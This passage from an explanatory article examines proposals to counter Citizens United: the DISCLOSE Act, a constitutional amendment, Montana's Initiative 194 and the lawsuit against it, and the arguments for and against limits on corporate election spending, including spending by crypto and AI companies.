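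Sheldon Whitehouse introduced the bill in the Senate, where it went to the Rules Committee, according to the U.S. Senate's *Democracy Is Strengthened by Casting Light On Spending in Elections Act* (2026). Its cosponsors include Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, two Democrats whose support from the crypto industry in 2024 evidently didn't stop them from backing stricter disclosure. This bill also expires in January and would face the same obstacles in the next Congress.

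### How far 22 states are from an amendment

An amendment is the only one of the three proposals that the courts could not strike down for conflicting with *Citizens United*. Depending on its wording, it could allow limits on everything from gifts to super PACs to ads that companies buy themselves. If it only permitted limits, it would change nothing until Congress or the states passed them.

Weissman says that 22 states have passed resolutions for an amendment. Those resolutions ask Congress to act and don't count as ratifications. Congress must first propose an amendment by a two-thirds vote in each house, which takes 67 votes in a full Senate. Then 38 states must ratify it. Even if all 22 did, supporters would need 16 of the remaining 28, and any 13 states could block it by doing nothing. The Constitution also lets 34 states call a convention to propose amendments, but a resolution asking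 Congress to propose an amendment doesn't count toward those 34. The president has no formal role, so Trump couldn't veto an amendment, but Democrats would still need many Republican votes to reach two-thirds of the Senate.

Some Democrats want a faster way to undo *Citizens United*. In December Representative Chris Deluzio proposed taking away the Supreme Court's authority to hear cases on campaign spending, according to Common Dreams' *House Democrat Pitches New Plan to Scrap Citizens United* (2026). The plan would have to become law, and although the Constitution lets Congress make exceptions to the Court's power to hear appeals, how far Congress can go is disputed. If lower courts could still hear these cases, *Citizens United* would remain a precedent, and the Supreme Court would be unable to overrule it.

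The table shows what each proposal would do to the main kinds of money.

| Kind of money | Abolish Super PACs Act | DISCLOSE Act | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company gifts to super PACs, such as most of the $517 million | Capped at $5,000 a year | Already public, but faster reports and owners' names | Could allow limits |
| Personal gifts to super PACs, such as the Brockmans' $50 million | Capped at $5,000 a year | Already public, but faster reports | Depends on the wording |
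| Gifts to nonprofits, such as Anthropic's $40 million | No cap | Donors named if the group spends on federal campaigns, with exemptions | Depends on the wording |
| Ads that companies buy themselves | No cap | More detail | Could allow limits |
| Gifts to state committees, such as Meta's $65 million | No cap | Little or no effect | Could allow limits |

### Montana's attempt through corporation law

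On November 3, Montana voters approved a fourth approach, Initiative 194, by 65% to 34% with nearly all votes counted, according to *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (Mabie, 2026). The initiative, known as the Montana Plan, bars companies from spending on local, state and federal elections in Montana. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court blocks it.

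The idea came partly from Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. A corporation exists only because state law creates it, and that law lists what the corporation may do. Moore argues that *Citizens United* protects a corporation's use of powers it already has, but doesn't require a state to grant the power to spend on politics. Under his argument, Montana would be declining to grant a power rather than restricting a right. According to Ballotpedia, the plan applies the same rule to out-of-state companies doing business in Montana, and those that break it would lose that privilege.

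The sponsors first tried to amend the state constitution, but the Montana Supreme Court unanimously rejected that proposal for breaking a rule that an amendment may make only one change (KPAX's *Montana Supreme Court rejects initiative on corporate political spending*). They then proposed an ordinary law instead.

The state Republican Party and several conservative nonprofits filed a federal lawsuit against the measure at 11:15 on election night, before the Associated Press had called the result. They say that it bans organizations' speech, that its terms are vague, and that the party will lose corporate money it uses to support candidates. The case, *Frontier Institute v. Knudsen*, went to Judge William Mercer, a Trump appointee (Winger, 2026, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative That Prohibits Corporations from Spending*). Attorney General Austin Knudsen then said his office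 would not defend the law (Ambarian, 2026, *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*), so its supporters may have to find another way to defend it.

Moore is right that no court has settled his exact question. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United* thought even this Supreme Court "would have some qualms" about making corporation law a First Amendment matter. But the majority in *Citizens United* rejected a very similar argument, reasoning that a state can't make companies give up free speech in return for legal advantages such as limited liability. If a state may withhold the power to spend on elections, it is hard to see why it couldn't also withhold the power to criticize the governor. The law will probably fail, though its theory is more serious than a simple attempt to ignore the Court.

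The measure also covers much more than companies like FanDuel and Coinbase. It applies to "nonprofits, trusts, partnerships, corporations, trade associations, or unincorporated associations," as quoted in the Pagosa Daily Post's *‘Montana Plan’ Targeting Corporate Money in Politics Secures Enough Ballot Signatures*. Supporters want this breadth because dark money flows through nonprofits. But the breadth also makes the law harder to defend, since many people join nonprofits to make political arguments together.

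Its direct effect on the $517 million would be small, because companies gave most of that to national committees. It would matter far more if Delaware, the legal home of many large companies, adopted something similar. A comparable law that Hawaii passed in May is also in court, and Moore says leaders from dozens of states have shown interest.

### The case against limits

The majority in *Citizens United* gave several reasons for protecting corporate political spending. Advertising costs money, so a limit on spending also limits how much a speaker can say and how many people hear it. Voters should decide for themselves which arguments to trust, and they lose information when the government silences a speaker. Most newspapers and broadcasters are corporations, so a government that could ban corporate political speech could ban theirs. The majority also defined corruption narrowly, as trading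 money for official acts, so it didn't count a politician's gratitude or a donor's easier access as corruption.

Reformers reply that a company isn't a citizen with opinions of its own, and that its managers are spending shareholders' money, though many shareholders may disagree with them. They usually propose exempting news organizations, as Montana's law does. That answers the immediate worry, but officials or judges then have to decide who counts as a news organization, which is uncomfortable during a campaign.

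Supporters of the reforms have a stronger reply on corruption. *Whitehouse Statement on Supreme Court Gutting Another Key Anti-Corruption Protection* (2026), from Sen. Sheldon Whitehouse's office, attacks *Citizens United* as resting on "false fact-finding." The Center for American Progress' *Undoing Citizens United and Reining In Super PACs* also calls super PACs' independence false. MAGA Inc. is the best evidence for this view. Trump has called its money his to control, and he met Reynolds American's executives two days after the company gave it $5 million. Even if the gift bought nothing, the meeting makes it hard to accept the Court's view that independent spending doesn't create the *appearance* of corruption.

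New evidence may not be enough to change the law. Montana's highest court upheld an earlier state ban, citing a history of corruption by mining companies, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2012 without hearing arguments. The justices remain divided. At the hearing in the party-spending case, Samuel Alito called *Citizens United* "much maligned," while Sonia Sotomayor said the Court made matters worse each time it interfered with Congress's design (PBS's *Supreme Court strikes limits on party spending in federal elections*).

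The Institute for Free Speech, which opposes limits on political speech, told Reuters in August that spending like that of the new super PACs is part of a system that embraces free speech. On this view, companies are one set of voices among many, and people who dislike an ad should respond with another. Sanders answers that ordinary people get one vote while billionaires can spend without limit through super PACs. Claypool similarly fears that corporate money will "drown out the voices of real voters." Sherrod Brown's win in November despite the crypto industry's spending against him is some evidence against that claim, but the results don't settle whether the money influences lawmakers.

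Opponents of limits also suspect that politicians will write them to protect themselves. Incumbents start with name recognition, staff and a list of donors. A challenger may need a few large backers to become known at all, and a $5,000 cap would greatly reduce how much those backers could help. Claypool's own complaint that industries use super PACs to "discipline sitting lawmakers" gives this argument some support, because it implies that the spending can threaten incumbents.

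Much of the corporate spending protects sitting politicians, since crypto and AI groups also spent heavily on safe seats and friendly incumbents. A cap would therefore take money from both incumbents and challengers, and nobody can say in advance which would lose more. The suspicion that politicians support limits out of self-interest also fits Maine and Montana poorly, because voters there passed the limits themselves.
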